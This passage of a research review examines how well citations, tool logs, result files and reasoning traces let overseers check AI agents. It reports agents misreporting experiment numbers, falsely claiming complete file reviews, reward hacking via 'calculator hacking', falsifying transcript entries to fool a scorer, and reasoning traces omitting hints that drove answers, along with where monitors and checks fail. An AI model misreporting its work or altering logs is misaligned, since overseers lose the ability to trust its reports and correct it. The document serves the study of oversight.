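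Fabrication has become rare mainly where models search. On a benchmark of Thai law, *NitiBench+* (2026), all 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations when they had a search tool, while some smaller models that rarely used the tool invented about a fifth of theirs. Without search, fabrication is still common. In the biomedical study, the five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent of their references. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that fabrication did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models. This pattern suggests that invented sources have become rare because of retrieval, more than because of any check on citations.

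*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 45.2 per cent of the legal provisions cited by 15 models were real but did not support the claim, and only 1.6 per cent did not exist. Misattributions made up about 97 per cent of the bad citations. Without an earlier measurement, we can't tell whether they rose in number or only as a share of bad citations.

The main comparison by Onweller and colleagues includes successive versions of the same models, which allows a limited before-and-after test. Newer versions were not consistently better or worse. Support fell from 58.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 47.7 per cent for GPT-5.4, and from 76.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2 per cent for Opus 4.6, but rose from 51.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. A switch from invented sources to real ones that do not support the claim cannot explain the falls.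 GPT-5.4 had only 1.7 percentage points fewer failed links than GPT-5.2 but 11 points more unsupported claims, and Opus 4.6 had slightly more failed links than Opus 4.5.

The number of misattributions per report could still have grown because reports now contain so many citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report on DeepResearch Bench. If an older system gave five citations per answer and 70 per cent of them supported the claims, each answer would contain one or two misattributions. A report with 100 citations would contain ten even if 90 per cent of them supported the claims. Longer reports with more sources would produce this increase without any substitution.

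One comparison between systems looks more like a trade-off. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six deep research systems on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to produce errors. It separated claims that no retrieved document supported from claims that cited the wrong document when another retrieved document supported them. OpenAI's system had a rate of 14.6 per cent for unsupported claims and 7.5 per cent for wrong citations, while Salesforce's had 10.6 and 21.4 per cent. But Grok had the highest rate of unsupported claims and the second-highest rate of wrong citations, so the pattern does not hold across all six. The systems also differ in their models and search methods, either of which could produce the contrast. Unsupported claims may also link to real pages, so a check that the cited page exists could miss some of them.

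## Tool logs and result files: real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents that run experiments produce code, command logs and result files as they work. An overseer can compare the agent's report with this record of the work itself, which should settle more than comparing it with somebody else's web page.

How much a tool log or result file can verify depends on the claim. Suppose an agent reports that a new method averaged 91 per cent accuracy over ten runs. If a complete log shows only nine runs, the report is wrong, and a checker can see that without knowing the subject. But a 91 in a result file could come from a single run, or from the older method used for comparison. Even if it is the right average, the file can't show whether the experiment was a fair test, and it may not show that the agent tried thirty versions and reported the best one.

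### Research papers with complete records

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a successful one would have to contain. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and submitted a new paper with their code and logs.

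The instructions included a strict provenance requirement that numbers in the paper trace to a log entry. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against this and other rules, all of which the agents had seen in advance.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's, while every paper from the other six agents failed. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not. Only two papers presented hard-coded values, typed directly into the code, as computed results.

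Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke the judge's verdicts down by criterion.

| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to the records | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed its stated method | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The paper reports baselines honestly | 8% |
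| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
| Results are not hard-coded | 1% |

Many of the failures were close to the truth. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the data), but the logs showed 320. Another reported results from ten random seeds (numbers that set a run's starting conditions), but the agent had used nine. Someone reading only the paper could not tell that anything was wrong.

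The judge was also one of the nine agents, and it gave its own papers the best grades. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, OpenAI's agents again scored highest, but 12 papers passed the integrity check instead of six. The choice of judge therefore affects the pass rates more than the ranking of the developers.

### Numbers that belong to something else

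A failed check on a number does not show whether the agent invented it or took it from the wrong place, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were not results; most were settings such as a tolerance or a threshold. The files supported 158 of the other 211. Another 47 appeared in the files only as the value of something else, such as a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no supporting entry anywhere.

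Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89 per cent) were in the files but in the wrong place. The share falls to 81 per cent after correcting for the sample's design, which deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already traced to a source. The table gives an example of each recurring pattern.

| What the paper reports | What the value is in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for a proposed encoder | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
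| A fidelity (closeness to the intended quantum state) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline run |
| An average error over three random seeds | The error for one seed, or the absolute error instead of the relative one |
| An error of 0.144 for a control that uses raw inputs | An error of 0.1437 for a version that uses a learned encoder |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
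| A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A training setting |

Some of these look like copying mistakes a tired person might make with a crowded spreadsheet, but they can change a paper's conclusion. If an agent reports the baseline's score as the new method's, a worse method looks as good as the baseline.

Both annotators co-wrote the study, and the second labelled only 48 of the numbers. They agreed on 94 per cent of those after the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. The first annotator later relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, and five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the study may have undercounted misattributed numbers.

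### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automatic test is an existence check, which searches the agent's files for the reported value. It accepted 208 of the 211 numbers, including 50 of the 53 that the files did not support. It accepted 87 per cent of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's two samples and 95 per cent in the other.

Short numbers match too many entries in the files. The value 0.1000 in the table, for example, matched 24. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this by shifting 1,351 reported values slightly, for instance from 0.4583 to 0.4590, so that each was certainly wrong. About 88 per cent of the shifted values still matched something in the files.

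That result also makes the split between 47 and six harder to interpret. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, we would expect a search to find about 47 of them anyway. The 1.57 seconds is almost certainly a coincidence, whereas the baseline's fidelity looks like a mix-up. The annotators didn't rely on matching alone, since at least three of the six numbers they labelled as missing did occur in the files. Even so, a label confirming that a number is in the files doesn't establish that the agent took it from there. A missing number is equally ambiguous, because the agent may have calculated it without saving it or quoted it from earlier research.

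An agent would gain little from replacing an invented number with a real one from the wrong experiment, because an overseer who relies on a search will accept most invented numbers too. Replacing an invented paper with a real one is more worthwhile, because an existence check exposes most invented papers.

A better check has to determine which run produced the value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to that number in the files.

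### The missing comparison

Misattributed numbers may be common in these papers for reasons other than the file requirement. A selection effect is unlikely to explain the mix of errors, since the study sampled papers that failed the integrity check as well as papers that passed. But every agent had to make its numbers traceable, and no comparison group worked on the same problems without that rule. It is therefore unclear whether the rule led agents to misattribute numbers instead of inventing them, reduced both kinds of error, or had no effect. The low rate of hard-coded results is also hard to interpret, because the rule may have deterred agents from hard-coding or they may have had no tendency to do it.

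The missing experiment would be straightforward to run, because software can save an agent's files whether or not the agent has been told that the numbers it reports must match them.

### Sound headlines and untraceable details

A judge that checks only a few numbers can miss a wider problem, as Claude Opus 5.5's papers show. Among the papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues could analyse, Opus 5.5's had an average integrity score of about 93 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper, so it mainly checked headline values. Opus 5.5 failed 14 per cent of those criteria, while the agents that never passed the integrity check failed 39 to 58 per cent.

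The automatic checker examined every number it could extract and produced a different result. It certified an average of 63 per cent of the numbers in Sol's papers but only 14 per cent of those in Opus 5.5's. Yet 99 per cent of Opus 5.5's values occurred somewhere in its files, so a simple search would have found almost nothing wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 handles its headline numbers much more carefully than the rest. However, the checker is deliberately strict and certifies only about a third of the numbers that people can trace, so most of the uncertified numbers may be fine. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of these by hand, they found that some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with numbers, while others were values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

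There is also no sign that checking headline numbers made Opus 5.5's other numbers worse. The six agents that never passed the integrity check had certification rates of 8 to 17 per cent, so Opus 5.5's rate was ordinary for an agent from outside OpenAI. It differed in having better headline numbers.

### Reports of work that never happened

Agents also report tests, searches and commands that they never ran. In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, which would make this a case of reward hacking. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

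Later models still have this problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. Every set fit within the model's context, and nothing stopped the model from reading all of it. The software recorded every tool call. The researchers counted a file as "touched" if the model received even one line found only in that file.

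| What happened in 1,140 runs | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 32% |
| It missed some files and disclosed this | 13% |
| It missed some files and did not disclose this | 19% |
| It missed some files and claimed a complete review | 36% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80 per cent were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. The figure ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. For the three GPT-5.6 models in the study, which OpenAI released after changing its training in response to o3, the figure was 94 per cent.

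Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77 per cent, but their users at least knew that some files still needed to be read.

These rates do not apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also asked for an account of the scope in every run, so the study cannot show whether asking for one increases false claims.

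Developers now measure this behaviour, with results that vary widely between tests. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety documents published with a release) for its Claude 5 models, and that the card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6 per cent in a coding test, down from 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file reviews, where the work was longer and more tedious, about 75 per cent of Fable 5's incomplete reviews were misleading.

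False reports are rarer in ordinary chatbot use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. A model grader found "lying about tools", a category OpenAI reports in its system cards, in 207 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. It found misrepresentation of completed work in about 259 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, almost the same rate as for GPT-5.2. These figures exclude OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose longer tasks give a model more to misreport.

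The software around the model sometimes contributes to the error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that, among runs it classed as semantically wrong, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0 to 42.5 per cent across 13 models. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call, the model had written a request for an action and a final answer in the same text. The software accepted the final answer and stopped before carrying out the action, so the answer contained the result the model had expected. Stopping the model after each request would prevent this error regardless of how honest the model is.

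### What automatic logs catch

Automatic logging did not prevent the agents' false claims about file reviews, but it exposed them, because the agents' own recorded tool calls contradicted the claims. Somebody still has to compare the report with the log, though a program can do much of this comparison for a claim such as "I read every file."

Even then, the log may record a step that the agent barely performed. In 18 per cent of the runs where agents opened every file, they read fewer than half of the lines. An overseer who checked only that the agent had opened each file would accept all of these reviews.

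Overseers also can't easily tell from a log when planned work was never scheduled. In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues inspected, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but wrote a program that launched them at only one. It then built a completion checker from that program's list of experiments. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. An overseer would have to compare the log with the original plan to notice the gap. Some of the research tasks required a timestamped plan for this purpose, but 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files and records of some kind.

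### Real tool calls behind false claims

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched the web. The log contains a real browser call, so a check for whether the model used the browser would pass. Only someone who read the call would see that it contained arithmetic instead of a search.

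In a December 2025 blog post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI traced calculator hacking to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Of the cases described so far, this is the closest to the mechanism behind the worry about provenance requirements. Training rewarded a sign that the model had consulted a source, and the model learned to produce the sign without consulting one. Calculator hacking later made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in use. But this is the company's own diagnosis, and it published no comparison between models trained with and without the bug. Nobody reported whether the empty tool calls replaced invented searches or were additional errors, so the case doesn't show substitution either. Williams and colleagues still found the behaviour in 35 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, up from 11 for GPT-5.2.

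A genuine, relevant tool call can also return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made models call a tool for a specific fact, such as an account balance, and arranged for every call to fail. Sometimes the tool reported an error, and sometimes it reported success but returned something like "#Zx!!" instead of the balance. In the second case, the log would show the right tool, the right account and a successful status, but the model might still give the customer an invented balance, such as $4,182.30.

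Given a typical instruction to answer from the tool's output, the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "redacted", 45 per cent of responses were dishonest.

The experiment also varied the instruction while keeping the questions and tool results the same, so it is one of the few controlled tests of a provenance requirement.

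| Instruction to the model | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about tool output | 10.2% |
| Base the answer on the value the tool returns | 14.1% |
| A stronger version of the same rule | 12.1% |
| Base the answer on the value, but first state whether retrieval succeeded or failed | 0.9% |

Requiring the answer to come from the tool seems to have increased fabrication. The difference was small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fabrication rose by 6 to 17 percentage points in three other models. The errors were no harder to catch, because every model had to call the tool whatever instruction it received, so the log would have looked the same.

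Giving the model a way to report that it had no evidence nearly eliminated the problem, even though the instructions still told it to rely on the tool. Naboulsi's experiment on citations did not test this combination.

The results should be read with caution because all four models are small or old by current standards. Every tool call failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra line would make models reject good values too. Sethi and colleagues also counted a response as fabrication if it repeated "#Zx!!" as the balance, which a customer would notice at once.

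### Falsified logs

All these checks assume that the log is accurate. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated a cybersecurity test in which agents wrongly expected a scorer to check how they had reached their answers. It found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, and concluded that the agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they expected this check. Software outside the agent's control therefore needs to record and store the log.

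## Citations and reasoning traces that do not show how an answer was reached

AI systems sometimes answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees. These post-rationalised citations pass a check of whether the document supports the claim, but they mislead the reader about where the claim came from. Several experiments have tried to measure how common they are.

### Correct and faithful citations

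Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if it passes a support check, and they distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. In their example, a model has to name the capital of Germany. One retrieved document says the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model that already knows the answer may cite the first document because it agrees, in which case the citation is correct but not faithful. A model that only looks for the word "Berlin" may cite the night-life document, which is misattribution.

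If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer or make the model rely on something else, and adding irrelevant material should not change the citation.

Wallat and colleagues added irrelevant material to documents given to Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They copied a few words from the model's answer onto the end of a different document and asked the question again. Among new answers that repeated the original statement, 12 per cent cited the altered document when it was a random one, 57 per cent when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. But they did not measure how often the model would have cited these documents without the added words.

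### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and the test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from a sentence onto the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it. The passage it did cite stays in place.
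3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.
4. The program subtracts the rate at which the model cites that passage without the planted words.

In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

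In the main version of the test, the control rate was zero, because removing the planted words restored the original prompt and the model gave its original answer. The control mattered more when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Between 79 and 90 per cent of the new answers cited that passage somewhere, but this is not evidence of post-rationalisation, because the figure without planted words was 100 per cent. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the rate was 11 to 20 per cent. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the particular statement, so their 55 per cent may not be inflated by citations made for other sentences.

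Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had built from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often the citation followed the planted words in the main version.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
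| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model's rate was about one in seven on two of the Wikipedia-based sets and one in eleven on the third. Training on correct answers did not reduce it. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller improvement. The only statistically clear difference was R-Search's increase of three percentage points on web text. Khan and Bhuyan's explanation is that the rewards never depended on which passage the model cited. Even a reward for supported citations, like DR Tulu's, would not distinguish a passage the model used from one that merely agrees with its answer.

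The comparison is limited because the agents normally run their own searches but here had to work from fixed passages. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions in one set, and the comparison didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

Khan and Bhuyan's test can't establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. Once the cartoon summary contains the planted words, a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite it. They acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. Moving a citation also doesn't show what produced the answer, since the model may well have originally taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article. The safer conclusion is that the choice of citation depends partly on matching words, so a citation is weak evidence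 of where an answer came from.

Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. *How Do LLMs Cite?* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with relevant and irrelevant documents, swapping parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts of the network involved in citing restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. However, the study did not trace how the model produced its answers, so it could not show that answering and citing are separate processes.

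### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that relies on the passages should give the false value, while one that relies on memory should repeat the original. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when the passages gave that year for the first iPhone, but when they dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, it still answered 1977 and cited them.

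Across six models with up to 14.8 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of those answers had a citation. An earlier version of the experiment produced much higher rates because it left the titles unchanged, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

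The rate also depends on how plausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 per cent when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is the better guide. The largest Qwen model's answers often included both the false date and the true one, with a warning that the source looked wrong, which is more useful to a reader than either date alone.

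Abbas and colleagues then found that software that checks whether a passage supports an answer did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees. That cannot explain this result, because the edit had removed the true value from every passage. The citations were misattributions that a careful reader could have caught, but the software did not detect that the number in the answer was missing from the cited passage. When a passage does agree with the model's memory, even a perfect support check cannot show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

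The experiment doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because it makes the passages disagree with the model's memory. A model may also have an answer in memory without using it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. This also limits automatic detection. The best method compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, and at most 45 per cent of the answers it flagged had come from memory.

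Asking for citations may make the problem worse. When Abbas and colleagues increased the number of sample answers with citations in the prompt from zero to four, the share of answers the model gave from memory rose from 5.4 to 12.6 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the requirement itself has an effect, because the samples may have changed more than the model's readiness to cite.

### When the origin of an answer matters

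Someone who wants to know when the Seljuk Empire began needs a reliable source that gives the date. If the citation leads to one, it doesn't matter whether the model read the date there or recalled it and added the citation afterwards. Post-rationalisation doesn't make a true, supported claim false, so it doesn't increase the number of false claims that get past an overseer.

Where an answer came from matters when an overseer uses citations to judge the system. Suppose a hospital installs an assistant meant to answer from its drug guidelines. A pharmacist checks 100 answers, finds that every citation supports its answer, and concludes that the assistant follows the guidelines. If it was answering from memory, the pharmacist has learned only that its memory and the guidelines agreed on those 100 questions. When the hospital lowers a recommended dose, the assistant may keep giving the old one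 and cite the revised page. Checking that answer against the cited page could catch the error, but the pharmacist could not have predicted it from the first 100 results. Those results would be an equally poor guide to how the assistant answers questions about rare drugs that the model learned little about in training. The pharmacist would learn more by changing some doses in a test copy of the guidelines and seeing whether the answers change.

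### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can likewise give a good argument for an answer that the model had already reached. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it reasoned, and compared it with a second model that read only the trace. On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the classifier could often predict the answer near the start, long before the trace revealed it. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the two improved at more similar rates. On a measure where zero means equal rates, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

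Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted a small model, Qwen3-4B, after each sentence of reasoning and made it answer at once. Its answer changed at some point on only 32 per cent of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The model may have been checking its answer in this later text, so the text is not necessarily a pretence. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred mostly in traces where the classifier's prediction shifted substantially, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty.

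Leaving out an influence that decided the answer is a more serious failure. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and a model judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

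| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same cases another way gave an overall figure of 82.6 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's judge found 74.8 per cent, whereas Young reports that Chen and colleagues found 39 per cent in 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, and the scoring and possibly the model version also differed.

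Overseers who see only the final answer learn much less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the same models' traces and answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of cases where the model followed the hint, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. The search terms included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which a long trace may contain by chance, so fewer traces may have mentioned the hint than these figures suggest. A short answer to a multiple-choice question also has little room for explanation, so omitting the hint is not necessarily concealment.

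Agents get much of their information from tools, where the problem appears to be worse. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They counted the answers that followed the preference when the reasoning trace recorded no decision to do so. Every model gave such answers more often when the clue came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

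They also tested a provenance requirement by telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The gap in omission rates between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models' traces omitted the influence of user messages more often. In GLM 5.2, by contrast, omissions for tool results fell by 4.5 points with almost no change for user messages. The requirement therefore made some models' traces more informative and others' less so. The measure was strict, however, because it counted a trace as an omission if the trace mentioned a preference without stating a decision to follow it.

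An overseer may still detect the influence from the answer itself. When Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to spot tailored answers, access to the traces helped slightly when the clues were in user messages and not detectably when they came from tools. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites evidence that the traces of most current frontier models are fairly useful for monitoring, though imperfect. It also describes earlier experiments in which training a model against a monitor of its traces made the traces less informative.

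## Evidence the checker cannot open, read or judge

A citation can reflect exactly how a system reached its answer and still be useless to a checker who cannot open the source, has no time to read it or lacks the training to judge it. Even a short, clear and genuine quotation can mislead a checker who cannot see the text around it.

| Barrier | Example | Would the checker know? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A dead link, a paywalled article, private data, a hidden reasoning trace | Usually |
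| Volume | A log with thousands of steps | Usually |
| Expertise | A page of pharmacokinetics | Sometimes |
| Context | A genuine quotation about a different drug | Seldom |

The last column matters because overseers can only reject or query evidence if they realise they have not properly examined it.

### Dead links and closed pages

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* measured how often cited links work. It covered ten systems' answers to the tasks in DeepResearch Bench and three models' answers to specialists' questions in 32 fields. The second set of answers alone contained 168,021 links. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed. The researchers classed dead links without an archived copy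 as hallucinated, meaning that the page had probably never existed.

Among the ten systems, 5 to 18 per cent of links failed, and 3 to 13 per cent had probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates of both. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight models with ordinary search, but most of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 per cent, and about two-thirds of its dead links had once led to real pages. The researchers call their estimates conservative, but they would have classed a real page as hallucinated if the archive had never copied it, so some rates could be too high. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

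The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests links, so the models could replace bad ones before finishing an answer. The table shows the results for 435 questions.

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool | Proposed links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

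The tool nearly eliminated links that demonstrably failed. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, benefited less because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5 per cent of its final links still didn't work.

The last column covers links for which the tool could not determine whether a page existed, because of paywalls, timeouts or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers tried 600 of these links in a real browser, 89 per cent led to pages that were live or that only blocked automated visitors, and 11 per cent were dead. A person could therefore open many pages that the software could not, though some would require a subscription.

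### What a checker loses without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had the same model judges assess the same answers with and without the source material. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer, although one included a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the system's reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

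Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it on a set of human-labelled claims, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but every judge without the source scored far below the lowest score with it.

When the judges had to find errors in news summaries, having a correct summary of the article instead of the article itself helped no more than having no source at all. Overseers who receive a provider's summary of a reasoning trace instead of the trace may have the same problem, although Kumar and colleagues did not test traces.

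Following an uninformed judge's advice can also make answers worse. In one experiment, models revised their answers after feedback from a judge that had not seen the user's instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84 to 70 per cent. Telling the models to revise without giving them feedback raised the share to 87 per cent.

### Long records

Length makes checking harder, but how much harder depends on the checker. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, with the relevant statement in the middle. Monitors that saw a single transcript did no better than chance at any length, because it did not contain the information they needed. When they also received a second transcript and a rule to apply, some did very well. But two of the seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on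 long ones, a drop that their results on short transcripts did not predict.

Kumar and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they hid the right source among ten irrelevant documents. The share of errors the judges found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Showing the judges only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source preserved 98 per cent of their ability to find errors. This suggests an overseer can cope with a long record if something reliable points to the right part of it. If the system under review chooses that part, the overseer may miss whatever the system leaves out.

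These tests used model checkers, so they do not show how quickly people's performance declines. Software can also fail for simpler reasons. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' automatic checker for research papers failed to finish 33 of 135 submissions because their files were too large.

### Genuine quotations without their context

Suppose a review article reads: "Milk has only a small effect on absorption of doxycycline. It greatly reduces absorption of tetracycline." An AI system asked how milk affects tetracycline could quote the words "Milk has only a small effect on absorption". Software would confirm that the words appear in the article, but a checker who could not open it could not tell that they refer to doxycycline.

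Kumar and colleagues adapt a condition from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that describes this problem. Let *w* be the full source, *h(w)* the part the checker sees, and *a(y, w)* the correct verdict on an answer *y*. The checker has seen enough only if, for any two possible sources *w* and *w′*,

*h(w)* = *h(w′)* implies *a(y, w)* = *a(y, w′)* for every *y*.

The quotation about milk fails this test because the same words could come from a passage about either drug, and the correct verdict depends on which drug it is. No checker, however skilled, could tell that from the quotation alone. The condition helps state the problem, but it does not predict how large the losses will be, and most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues drew from their theory failed.

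Research on AI debate has tested people and models in this position. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI output that the overseer could not fully evaluate alone. Two experts argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them.

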